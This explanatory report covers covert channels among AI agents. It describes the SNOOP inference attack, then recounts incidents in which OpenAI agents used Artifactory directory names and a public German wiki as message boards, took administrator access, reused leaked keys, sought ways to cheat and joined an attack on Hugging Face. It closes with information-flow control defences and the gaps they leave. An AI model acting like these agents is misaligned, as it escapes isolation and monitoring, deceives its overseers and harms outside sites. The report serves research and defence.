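Liang and colleagues then built a system called SNOOP that chooses each new set of resources according to the agent's previous choice. They ran it against four agents, including Codex, with three models each. One task set had 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The other had 378 conversation turns based on 26 fictional people, with personal facts such as location and employment.

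The researchers scored the reconstructions with F1, which combines the share of inferred facts that are correct with the share of true facts recovered and has a maximum of 1. SNOOP scored 0.89 for the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.79 for those in the conversations, using about six probes per query. It scored 0.80 for the personal profiles.

These averages leave out the 6% of StackExchange questions and 17% of conversation turns for which the attacker obtained no usable sequence of choices. In a separate test on Codex with GPT-5.5, the researchers counted such failures as zero, and the scores were 0.81 and 0.80. Replacing the agent's real choices with random ones reduced the scores to about 0.1, and reconstructing the query from only a general topic gave 0.13 and 0.12. SNOOP therefore got most of its information from the agent's choices rather than from guessing.

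The main limit on these results is that the researchers put the attacker's link where agents were likely to find it. They copied 42,000 web pages, used trial runs to find which ones agents opened early, and added the link to 2,600 of them. A real attacker would first have to get a link onto a page that the target's agent visits. That is easier for the owner of a popular website, who can already see which of the site's pages each visitor opens. The study therefore shows how much an agent's choices can reveal to a site it visits, but not how often this happens to ordinary users.

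Liang and colleagues tried four existing defences, including the information-flow control system of Costa and colleagues, and none lowered the scores by more than 0.03. All four let the agent choose among relevant links, and the resulting requests contained no private text for a filter to find.

Their own defence resembles Lampson's masking. The agent first downloads everything a page links to, whatever its user wants, and then chooses from the local copies. If it later needs something else, it mixes that request with random ones. This cut the scores to 0.39 for both StackExchange questions and personal profiles.

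The attacker still recovered 91% of the true StackExchange concepts under this defence, but only 29% of its inferences were correct, down from 87%. When an agent downloads everything, an observer who assumes that every download reflects the user's interests will identify most of the true interests, along with many false ones. The 91% recovery rate therefore probably overstates how much useful information still leaks. The defence required more than four times as many page downloads, and the agents took about 1.3 times as long.

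## Recorded incidents: agents passing messages through package caches and public websites

In two incidents in 2026, agents set up the channel themselves, unlike in most of the laboratory experiments. Some left notes for one another in OpenAI's internal store of software packages, and others posted thousands of messages on a public wiki. In both cases, OpenAI was training or testing the agents, not running them for customers.

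### From a stray file to a message board

OpenAI runs each of its research agents in a separate container with restricted network access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages and keeps copies of them. Many agents shared one Artifactory installation and one set of login credentials.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an agent in a training run that had to complete a spreadsheet on May 8 using Google Drive documents it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but its attempt left a file there. This may not have been the first such file, because the report's table of events dates the earliest to April 20, without explaining what it was for.

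On May 12, an agent in another run was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Starting the next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found similar notes and added their own requests. They used the credentials OpenAI had given them and did not need to exploit any vulnerability.

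The May 8 file persisted by accident, but the May 12 note was a deliberate message to another agent. OpenAI does not report whether anyone sent the protein file. The earliest two-way exchange in its table of events took place on June 17, on a second Artifactory installation.

An internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board on May 26. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on July 4. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control, took the installation offline on July 5 and started a rebuilt one the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board and did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

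The rebuild erased the old messages. OpenAI also removed the shared credentials from new research runs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. These were sensible repairs after a break-in, but agents had never needed to break in to use the message board.

### A new board in directory names

Evaluations resumed on July 7 and included ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, all meant to be isolated from one another.

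OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), shows that the new board began with a side channel. Other agents had only been installing software, but Artifactory's cache revealed which packages they had fetched, so an agent that looked there could tell that many others were running at the same time.

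On July 8, one agent found that it could create directories in this cache. It made several as a test while looking for a way to cheat on its task. About seven hours later, it concluded that the task was impossible and realised that other agents could read the directory names. Around 23:00 UTC, it created a directory and put a request for help in its name.

OpenAI's table of events lists the first message-board entry at 16:01 that day. The earlier time is probably when an agent created its first test directory, and 16:01 is probably when the same agent posted its first real message. If so, the route was open for seven hours before an agent used it to communicate.

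Creating a directory required only the access that agents needed to install packages. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, JFrog did not explicitly design Artifactory to prevent its users from communicating. Agents could therefore have kept exchanging messages through it even if an operator had fixed every vulnerability in the software. In Kemmerer's matrix, the row for directory names would show that a package user's operations can modify them (M) as well as read them (R). An analyst could easily leave out the M, because most people think of a package cache as somewhere to download from.

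Other agents found the board quickly. One described it in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, 121 hours after the first message, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about 580 an hour. Traffic peaked on July 11 and fell sharply after many runs ended at once early the next day, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

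Text messages made up most of this total. Wijk and colleagues sorted roughly 63,000 of them into three main categories. Agents shared information or ideas in 59% of these messages, asked questions or made requests in 30%, and reported results in 11%.

Files took up far more space. Agents split each one into hundreds or thousands of pieces and put each piece in a separate directory name. The board received about 973,000 such pieces between July 7 and July 13. The two that Wijk and colleagues reproduce have 180 characters each, which is about 1,000 bits at six bits per character. If these are typical, the files alone carried about a billion bits, or more than 2,000 bits per second on average, over 20 times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate. The useful rate was probably lower, since the investigators could decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Although each name carried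 little data, nothing seems to have stopped agents from creating nearly a million of them.

### State that outlasted the agents

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a compressed file of notes, and the new agent later directed the work of hundreds of others. Giving each run its own container did not prevent the agents from sharing notes, because the notes were outside the container.

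The material remained available after both agents stopped. A later group of agents rediscovered the board after July 13. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the cache and used them to regain administrator access.

The agents also organised the board as it grew. By July 9, the list of entries was so long that one agent made a separate directory as its mailbox, but no other agent wrote to it. Another agent apparently came up with the same idea about five hours later, and this time others copied it. Agents also posted notices asking others to hold off from changing shared files, which worked some of the time. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

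Any agent could post under any name, and on July 13 one admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages, but at least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. They suggest that copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks, already shared the necessary context. This supports Schroeder de Witt's concern that such agents need little prior agreement. But the agents did not all converge on the same place. The founder of the main board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier.

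About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. An agent had posted login credentials for Hugging Face on July 10, and later agents used information from the board to get further into the company's systems. This leaves little doubt that agents read one another's messages and acted on them. Their reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the other agents.

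The two reports differ somewhat about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

### Which agents took part

Most agents never joined the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, then no more than 6% did.

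The agents that joined mostly had very difficult tasks. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Counting each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An unsolved task may still be solvable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than OpenAI lists as unsolved. Some of those tasks may have a correct answer on record because a model got it in an unintended way, but neither report explains the difference.

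OpenAI also gave agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents given more reasoning were more likely to explore their surroundings and end up on the board. Because OpenAI set these amounts, this result is stronger evidence of causation than the link with difficulty. But it doesn't show that extra reasoning makes an agent more inclined to break rules, because an agent that works longer also has more time to run out of legitimate ideas and to come across a board that others have already built.

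Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. Neither report gives the number of agents that OpenAI launched with each model, so we can't tell how much more likely agents running on the research model were to join.

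### Unauthorised messages during training

The research model may have learnt to communicate this way before July. OpenAI sometimes trains its models with an official tool for working in groups. When it later reviewed the models' reasoning during training, it found rare cases of agents using improvised channels while that tool was switched off. Typically, one agent wrote a note in shared infrastructure, often as a reminder to itself or to test a system. Another agent then found the note, inferred that other agents were present, and began using the same place to collaborate.

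OpenAI believes the models generalised from the official tool, which had taught them that working together helps. It also acknowledges that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. The research model had been in training while the first Artifactory board existed, so it may also have had direct practice. OpenAI's review does not separate these explanations.

OpenAI measured how often agents communicated without authorisation in one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed this increase.

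This evidence comes from a single run, which OpenAI reviewed afterwards, knowing what it was looking for. It shows that unauthorised communication can become more serious during training, but not how often that happens. The behaviour also differs from the organic implicit memory that Salem and colleagues suspected might arise, because these agents wrote to shared places instead of hiding state in their answers.

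### Search queries that became web pages

Agents can also leave messages unintentionally. In March 2026, Anthropic described its Claude Opus 4.6 model's behavior on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that agents answer by searching the web. Some shopping websites automatically create a permanent page for each search query. When an agent searched such a site for part of a BrowseComp question, search engines could list the resulting page and later agents could find it.

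A query can reveal how an earlier agent divided up the question or what it had guessed, even if these pages did not contain answers. One agent correctly worked out from the pages that several others had searched for the same puzzle, and that the pages did not match what it was looking for. The website's owner had no part in the test.

The effect of old queries on performance is unclear because Anthropic's score corrections cover unintended solutions in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, with a better check for cheating, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent result and 11 more in the multi-agent result. Anthropic repeated the 11 multi-agent questions with the leaked material blocked, and the model still got eight right. The corrections lowered each score by 0.24 percentage points.

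Every new test run could add more pages, and Anthropic found that blocking individual web addresses was not enough. The agents did not have to break any rules or know about one another, and an operator who looked only for suspicious messages would have found ordinary searches.

### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

In September 2026, four independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that agents had used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German wiki about programming, as a message board. The agents' task was to look up information on the web. Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the agents should have been able to read the internet but not write to it.

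The agents could still write, apparently because OpenAI's controls relied on a mistaken assumption. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the controls seem to have treated a request to fetch a page as harmless, although some old websites let the same kind of request change a page. An analyst would have had to mark M (modify) for an operation that looks as if it only reads.

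In Willison's timeline, based on the researchers' report, agents made test edits on a related wiki on May 11 and began posting lists of links on DseWiki on May 24. A moderator removed these as spam on June 2. On June 16, activity rose suddenly, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, or 77 an hour. When a moderator deleted pages, agents made backup copies and told one another where to find them. The edits stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2. The messages suggest that the agents had a time limit and left answers so that others could finish sooner.

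The researchers found about 18,000 posts, although Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, according to tbreak. The posts appeared under 3,700 names that the agents chose for themselves, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. That is about five posts per name, but the number of agents could be quite different from the number of names, because one agent can use several names and two agents can choose the same one.

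At first the researchers had only circumstantial evidence that the agents came from OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that roughly half of the accounts had names referring to the company, which is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name. The researchers also found that visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses had come to the site shortly before the activity stopped, and inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The visits are stronger evidence, although the burst in July suggests that any shutdown did not cover every run.

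OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. It called the episode a case of misalignment similar to those it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. It promised to publish a reporting framework.

It is less clear what OpenAI knew before September. Reuters, citing unnamed people, reported that officials had learnt of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. EU law generally gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models.

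Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the agents settled on this wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned the address in training, so that new agents started out with it. If so, part of the channel was in the model's weights. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation.

### Traces on other websites

The researchers' report prompted volunteers to search for more sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages, including some about a task on Iowa cancer statistics.

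Agents left a trace similar to the BrowseComp pages when they requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university publishes statistics on visits to its website, so the agents' queries about crime data ended up in a public log, along with someone's access key. It is unclear from the log whether the agents meant other agents to read what they sent.

This later evidence is much weaker than the evidence for DseWiki. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, one group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds were only a handful of posts, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most sites to any company. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

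In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported more activity that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), the foundation said the agents had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent millions of requests to its servers. The wiki edits alone do not show that the agents were sending messages to other agents.

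### Intent, visibility and time to recognition

| Case | What the agents intended | Who could read it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory, from May 12 | Requests to other agents, after an earlier stray file | OpenAI staff with access | 14 days until a team noticed; 54 until OpenAI took the installation offline |
| Artifactory, from July 8 | Sharing files, ideas and assignments | OpenAI staff with access | 12 days until responders disabled it |
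| BrowseComp queries | Only to search | Anyone | Unknown |
| DseWiki, from May 24 | Sharing answers and ways around restrictions | Anyone | 9 days until a moderator removed posts as spam; 103 until researchers published |

Being public did not make the wiki posts much easier to recognise, because the moderator could read every word but had no reason to know that OpenAI was running a test. OpenAI's staff did recognise a message board in Artifactory in June, but they did not consider it important enough to stop the run.

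Several of the warnings at OpenAI came from side effects rather than the messages themselves. The June alert concerned a scan of the network, the July 5 alert followed the outage, and the July 19 alert concerned unusual use of account permissions. The next day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Agents that exchanged the same messages more slowly, without attacking anything, might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning.

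Although the files were compressed, most of the messages were also fairly easy to read once someone found them, because they used ordinary words and abbreviations. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, paraphrasing agents' final answers erased the simpler hidden marks. Paraphrasing would not have affected these messages because the agents wrote them outside their final answers.

### Limits of the investigations

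The accounts of events before late June come mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data were from July 7 or later. OpenAI set this scope, could redact non-public information, and allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not verify OpenAI's separate report.

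Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves or rerun the research model to test how it would behave without the board. Nolan's first article quotes several critics of these terms, including the AI researcher David Krueger, who argued that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

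OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory in that period. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. However, they obtained their copy of the board after agents had gained administrator access on July 19, so they cannot rule out that agents had changed or deleted some entries.

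OpenAI's selection of transcripts is a bigger problem for explaining why agents joined. OpenAI mainly searched for agents that had interacted with the board, so the investigators had almost no comparable data on the thousands that hadn't. They can describe how participants reasoned, but they can't tell whether other agents found the board and decided to stay away.

The Nightingale researchers had less evidence. They could read the agents' public posts but not their instructions or private reasoning, so some of their account is educated guesswork. For example, they could see from a post that an agent had shared an answer, but not what OpenAI had told it about contacting other agents.

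Wijk and colleagues had the opposite problem, with about 1,300 transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed by the investigators for a while. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra said the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

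## Formal guarantees: information-flow control for agents

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label through every computation and checks it before the agent acts. A private text keeps its label whether the agent quotes it, compresses it or spreads it over a thousand directory names. The system can therefore track the text even when it is disguised, whereas a monitor that looks for suspicious messages has to recognise them. At OpenAI, a crash or a network scan often drew attention before the messages did.

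Several research groups have built such systems for agents, and some offer formal guarantees. These guarantees are narrower than they may sound.

### Labels that form a lattice

In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed that security labels form a lattice. In a lattice, any two labels have a combined label, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Costa and colleagues use this structure in FIDES, their information-flow system for agents. They write a ⊑ b if information may flow from label a to label b, and a ⊔ b for the combined label of a and b.

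A useful confidentiality label is the set of people who may read something. If Ana, Ben and Cal may read a sales report, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read a salary list, then only Ben and Cal may read a document that draws on both:

- {Ana, Ben, Cal} ⊔ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}

An integrity label can be the set of people who might have written something. This set grows when documents are combined, because anyone who could change either source could influence the result. The simplest version has only two integrity labels, and combining trusted with untrusted data gives untrusted data (trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted). A full label covers both confidentiality and integrity, so a summary of a secret file and a stranger's email is both secret and untrusted.

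Combining data can only make a label stricter. Relaxing a label requires an authorised exception, called declassification for confidentiality and endorsement for integrity. Endorsement allows a program to treat some untrusted data as trusted.

### Labels through a model call

Since any part of a prompt may have influenced the answer, Costa and colleagues give the answer the combined label of everything the model received:

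- label(answer) = label(conversation) ⊔ label(tool descriptions)

If the answer requests a tool call, the system checks the request before running the tool. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the first, a consequential action, such as a payment, needs a trusted request with trusted arguments. Under the second, data may go to a destination only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data:

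- readers(destination) ⊆ readers(argument), for every argument sent there

After an approved call, the system labels the result:

- label(result) = label(request) ⊔ labels(arguments) ⊔ labels(everything the tool may read)

Anything the tool may write gets the same label. Appending to a file must also count as reading it, since the old text remains in the file.

The rule for answers is safe but imprecise. After a few steps, nearly everything may carry every restriction, which is called label explosion. Researchers have proposed more permissive rules to avoid this.

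### A private key in a copied file

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident, observed with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, that these rules could prevent. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project also publishes the key.

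Both requests in this example come from the user, and nobody attacks the agent, so the first policy, which requires trusted requests, would let the agent publish. Costa and colleagues note that using this policy alone means assuming that any disclosure a trusted user requests is intentional. That assumption is false here, so only the confidentiality policy helps.

Adam and colleagues instead write a separate policy for each tool call and enforce it with a small sandbox inside the tool. The sandbox can hide the configuration file from the publishing command, so the rest of the project is still published. The trace below, however, applies the rules of Costa and colleagues. It assumes that the developer, Dana, has labelled the old file as readable only by Dana, and that anyone can read the GitHub project.

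| Step | Label of the agent's context | Label of the copied file | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for a new project | Everyone | No file yet | None needed |
| The agent reads the old file | Dana | No file yet | Passes, because the text stays with Dana |
| The agent writes the copy | Dana | Dana | Passes, because the folder is on Dana's computer |
| The agent tries to publish | Dana | Dana | Fails, because everyone can read GitHub |

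The last check fails because the agent produced the publishing command from a context that only Dana may read. Using a copy command to avoid looking at the key would not help, because the command would still read the file and its reply would get Dana's label.

Adam and colleagues also tested a harmless version in which the file held only a debugging setting. If that file were labeled public, every step in the table would pass.

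### The same task in two sessions

Now suppose Dana closes the agent after it has copied the file, and the next day asks a new session to publish the project. The new context is empty, so its label is public. The publishing command's only argument is the folder name, which comes from Dana's request and is also public. The context label that stopped the leak in the first version no longer exists.

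| Label saved with the copied file? | What the check covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Arguments and files | The file counts as public, and the key leaks |
| Yes | Arguments only | The folder name is public, and the key leaks |
| Yes | Arguments and every file the command will read | The system blocks the command |

As Costa and colleagues word it, the confidentiality policy covers information sent in an argument, but the key in the middle row is in a file. To label a tool's results, their system already needs a list of what the tool may read, so an operator could run the confidentiality check on that list too. The list has to be complete. For example, Git publishes old versions of files along with current ones, so the history also needs labels.

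Adam and colleagues show one way to draw up part of such a list. Their prototype analyses a tool's code to identify its effects, such as writing files or opening network connections. It works for tools written in the programming language Rust, but it cannot analyse what happens inside shell commands or databases.

Operating systems researchers dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. HiStar, a research system that Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues presented in 2006, keeps a label on every file and every running program. A program must accept a private file's restrictions before reading it, and after that it can't send anything to the network without special authority. On such a system, Git could read Dana's configuration file or publish the project, but not both. Restarting the agent wouldn't remove the labels, because HiStar stores them on disk with the files.

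HiStar makes programs accept restrictions explicitly because, if a label rose automatically whenever secret data arrived, another program could learn something by watching the label change.

### Labels on an agent's memories

Memory entries need labels, just as files do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that information leaks between sessions by default unless an agent's memory has mandatory labels.

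In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give an example about trust. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details, but an attacker has changed the bank account in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The user's own request is enough to send the money to the wrong account, so the attacker doesn't need to plant any instruction.

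SPA splits each saved result into a value, a label and a description. Tuesday's planning model receives only the description, which covers the kind of data and why Monday's plan needed it. Monday's planner wrote the description before any tool ran, so the attacker could not have put text in it. When Tuesday's plan retrieves the account number, SPA restores Monday's label, so the number still counts as untrusted. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan before running any of it. It would also reject an honest invoice from the same source.

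SPA leaves a small signal because it saves results only after a request succeeds. Later planners can infer from an entry that the earlier run finished, and whether it finished may have depended on private or untrusted data. SPA's labels also cover only its own store. If a tool writes a file to disk and a later run reads it, the contents get the standard label that the operator assigned to the reading tool, whatever they are. Protecting Dana's key would require labels in the file system or a very cautious standard label for all files.

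An attacker can also try to change a stored label. *MemLineage* (2026), which describes another system that labels memory entries, criticises an earlier one, NeuroTaint, for not protecting its labels cryptographically. Anyone who can write to the memory store undetected could then relabel an untrusted entry.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, protects agents against instructions hidden in the data they read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose the user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a 3pm meeting.

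- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. It never sees what the tools return.
- An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
- A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the channel and extracts Bob's address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable.
- Every value has "capabilities", which record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines them and allows or refuses the call.

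If a stranger posts in the channel that Bob has a new address, the plan stays the same, because the privileged model never reads the post. But the quarantined model may return the address the stranger posted. The only remaining defense is the capabilities, which record that the address came from the channel, so a policy can block messages to addresses from that source.

Separating the two models is meant to provide control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, defines this as confining the agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still decide which branch of the plan the agent follows, which the paper calls branch steering and does not count as a violation.

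*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem and that its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. The basic argument for CaMeL is still fairly convincing, since a model can't follow instructions it never receives. Capability tracking is more delicate, and its guarantee depends on the interpreter's code being correct.

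Like FIDES, CaMeL trusts the user and the planning model. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both also trust the tools' code.

### FIDES

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planning model chooses one step at a time, so the planner has to receive some of the results. When a tool returns a result with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. It passes all other results to the planner directly.

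The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable's contents and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable. If the planner opens a variable, the conversation takes on that variable's label, which may rule out some later tool calls.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar if there is one. FIDES stores the emails in variables. The planner uses the quarantined model to check them for a request, then reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. One bit of information from the emails has influenced the plan. The emails may also have influenced the calendar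 entry, which a stricter policy could prevent by requiring the tool's arguments to be trusted.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues aim at a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that differ only in their secrets, which they write as d₁ =L d₂. Let g describe what one particular sequence of steps does to the data. Explicit secrecy requires, for every sequence that the agent might follow:

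- if d₁ =L d₂, then g(d₁) =L g(d₂)

The guarantee means that if the agent repeated the same steps with different secrets, the public data would come out the same. Publishing Dana's key violates this, since a different key would produce a different public file.

Costa and colleagues argue that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy. The argument assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, that the labels are right, and that the system has an accurate record of what each tool may read and write. Garby and colleagues describe the result as a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop. This somewhat overstates it, since Costa and colleagues say that full noninterference would be too restrictive.

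### Choices that reveal secrets

The phrase "exactly the same steps" is the weak point. Suppose a hospital agent reads a confidential record and, only if the patient has cancer, calls a tool that pages the oncologist. The tool takes no arguments, and a board in the corridor shows when someone has used it.

Of the two possible sequences, one puts "oncologist paged" on the board regardless of what is in the record, and the other puts nothing there. Each gives the same public result for every possible record, so each satisfies explicit secrecy. Yet anyone who looks at the board can work out the diagnosis. Researchers call this an implicit flow because a decision reveals the secret without copying it anywhere.

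This gap helps explain why FIDES made almost no difference to SNOOP, the attack that inferred users' interests from an agent's choice of links.

Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such flows because, they argue, a stronger guarantee would come close to banning every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks data on Android phones, make the same compromise. It seems reasonable when the danger comes from outsiders and the planner can be trusted, but an untrustworthy planner could encode a message in its choice of tools.

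CaMeL goes further with a strict mode that also tracks which decisions led to each action. This handles two examples that, according to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's designers considered: a plan that contacts an outside server only if a secret condition holds, and a plan in which an error prevents a later visible action. If the hospital's policy allowed only the patient's doctors to see anything derived from the record, strict mode should prevent the agent from putting the page on a public board.

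Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking still misses some leaks. Suppose a public flag starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if a secret condition holds. If the program changes the flag, CaMeL marks it as secret. If the program skips the change, the flag keeps its public label, although "yes" now reveals that the condition was false. A tracker that follows only the steps a program takes cannot label the steps it skips. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

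They also found a leak in how CaMeL recovers from errors. When a policy stops a plan, ordinary Python code outside the tracked interpreter tries again. Whether the policy stopped the plan may depend on a secret, so each attempt could reveal one bit. Because nothing tracks the retries, a program could in principle reveal the whole secret this way, even though a single bit would hardly matter. CaMeL censors error messages because they could leak information, but it does so without a formal guarantee.

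Both leaks require a plan that contains the leaking code. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan. The designers trust this model and it never reads an attacker's text, so if it is honest, it would probably write such code only by accident. The criticism is much more serious for agents that might signal to one another, because the planner itself may be trying to leak information.

SPA avoids the problem with skipped branches by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It gives every step in either branch the condition's label, because the agent hasn't chosen a branch yet. A refusal at that stage also can't depend on anything the plan would have read. Nikolaou and colleagues also check CaMeL's plans in advance, but mainly to enforce rules about sequences, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network.

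### A theorem that covers choices

Garby and colleagues later designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. In one example, a program tells the model in a public conversation that x is false. If a secret flag is set, the program then tells the model that x is true. Finally, it asks the model for x. When the flag is set, LLMbda stops the program at the second message, because sending it would make a public conversation depend on a secret.

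They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language whose software checks each step. The proof also covers the interpreter that calls the model.

Because model outputs are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets. Let P₀ and P₁ give the probability of each final result as a public observer would see it, and let u₀ and u₁ be the probabilities that the runs never produce a result, whether because they go on forever or because LLMbda stops them. Then:

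- ½ Σ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)| ≤ (u₀ + u₁) / 2

If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and the observer learns nothing from the results. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, the difference is at most 0.03. The bound is loose for a program that often gets stuck, so an operator should monitor how often that happens.

The agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda first tests its plan on made-up data to keep failures from leaking information. It can make mistakes and read error messages without learning anything private, and it acts on the real data only when the plan works.

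The theorem assumes that each answer from the model is a separate random draw whose probabilities depend only on the conversation that the program sent. If the provider kept a memory between calls and used it in later answers, this assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply. A prompt cache doesn't violate the assumption, because caching leaves the answers unchanged. But the theorem describes only final conversations and values, so it doesn't cover how quickly an answer arrives.

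| System | What the planner sees | Guarantee | Support for it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The request, but no tool results | Untrusted data can't add steps to the plan | Informal argument | Skipped branches, retries, timing |
| FIDES | Results that don't raise the conversation's label | Explicit secrecy | Formal definition and argument | Choice and order of actions, timing |
| LLMbda | Whatever the program allows | Noninterference, except through runs that don't finish | Proof checked by computer | Unfinished runs, timing |

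### Labels lost between agents

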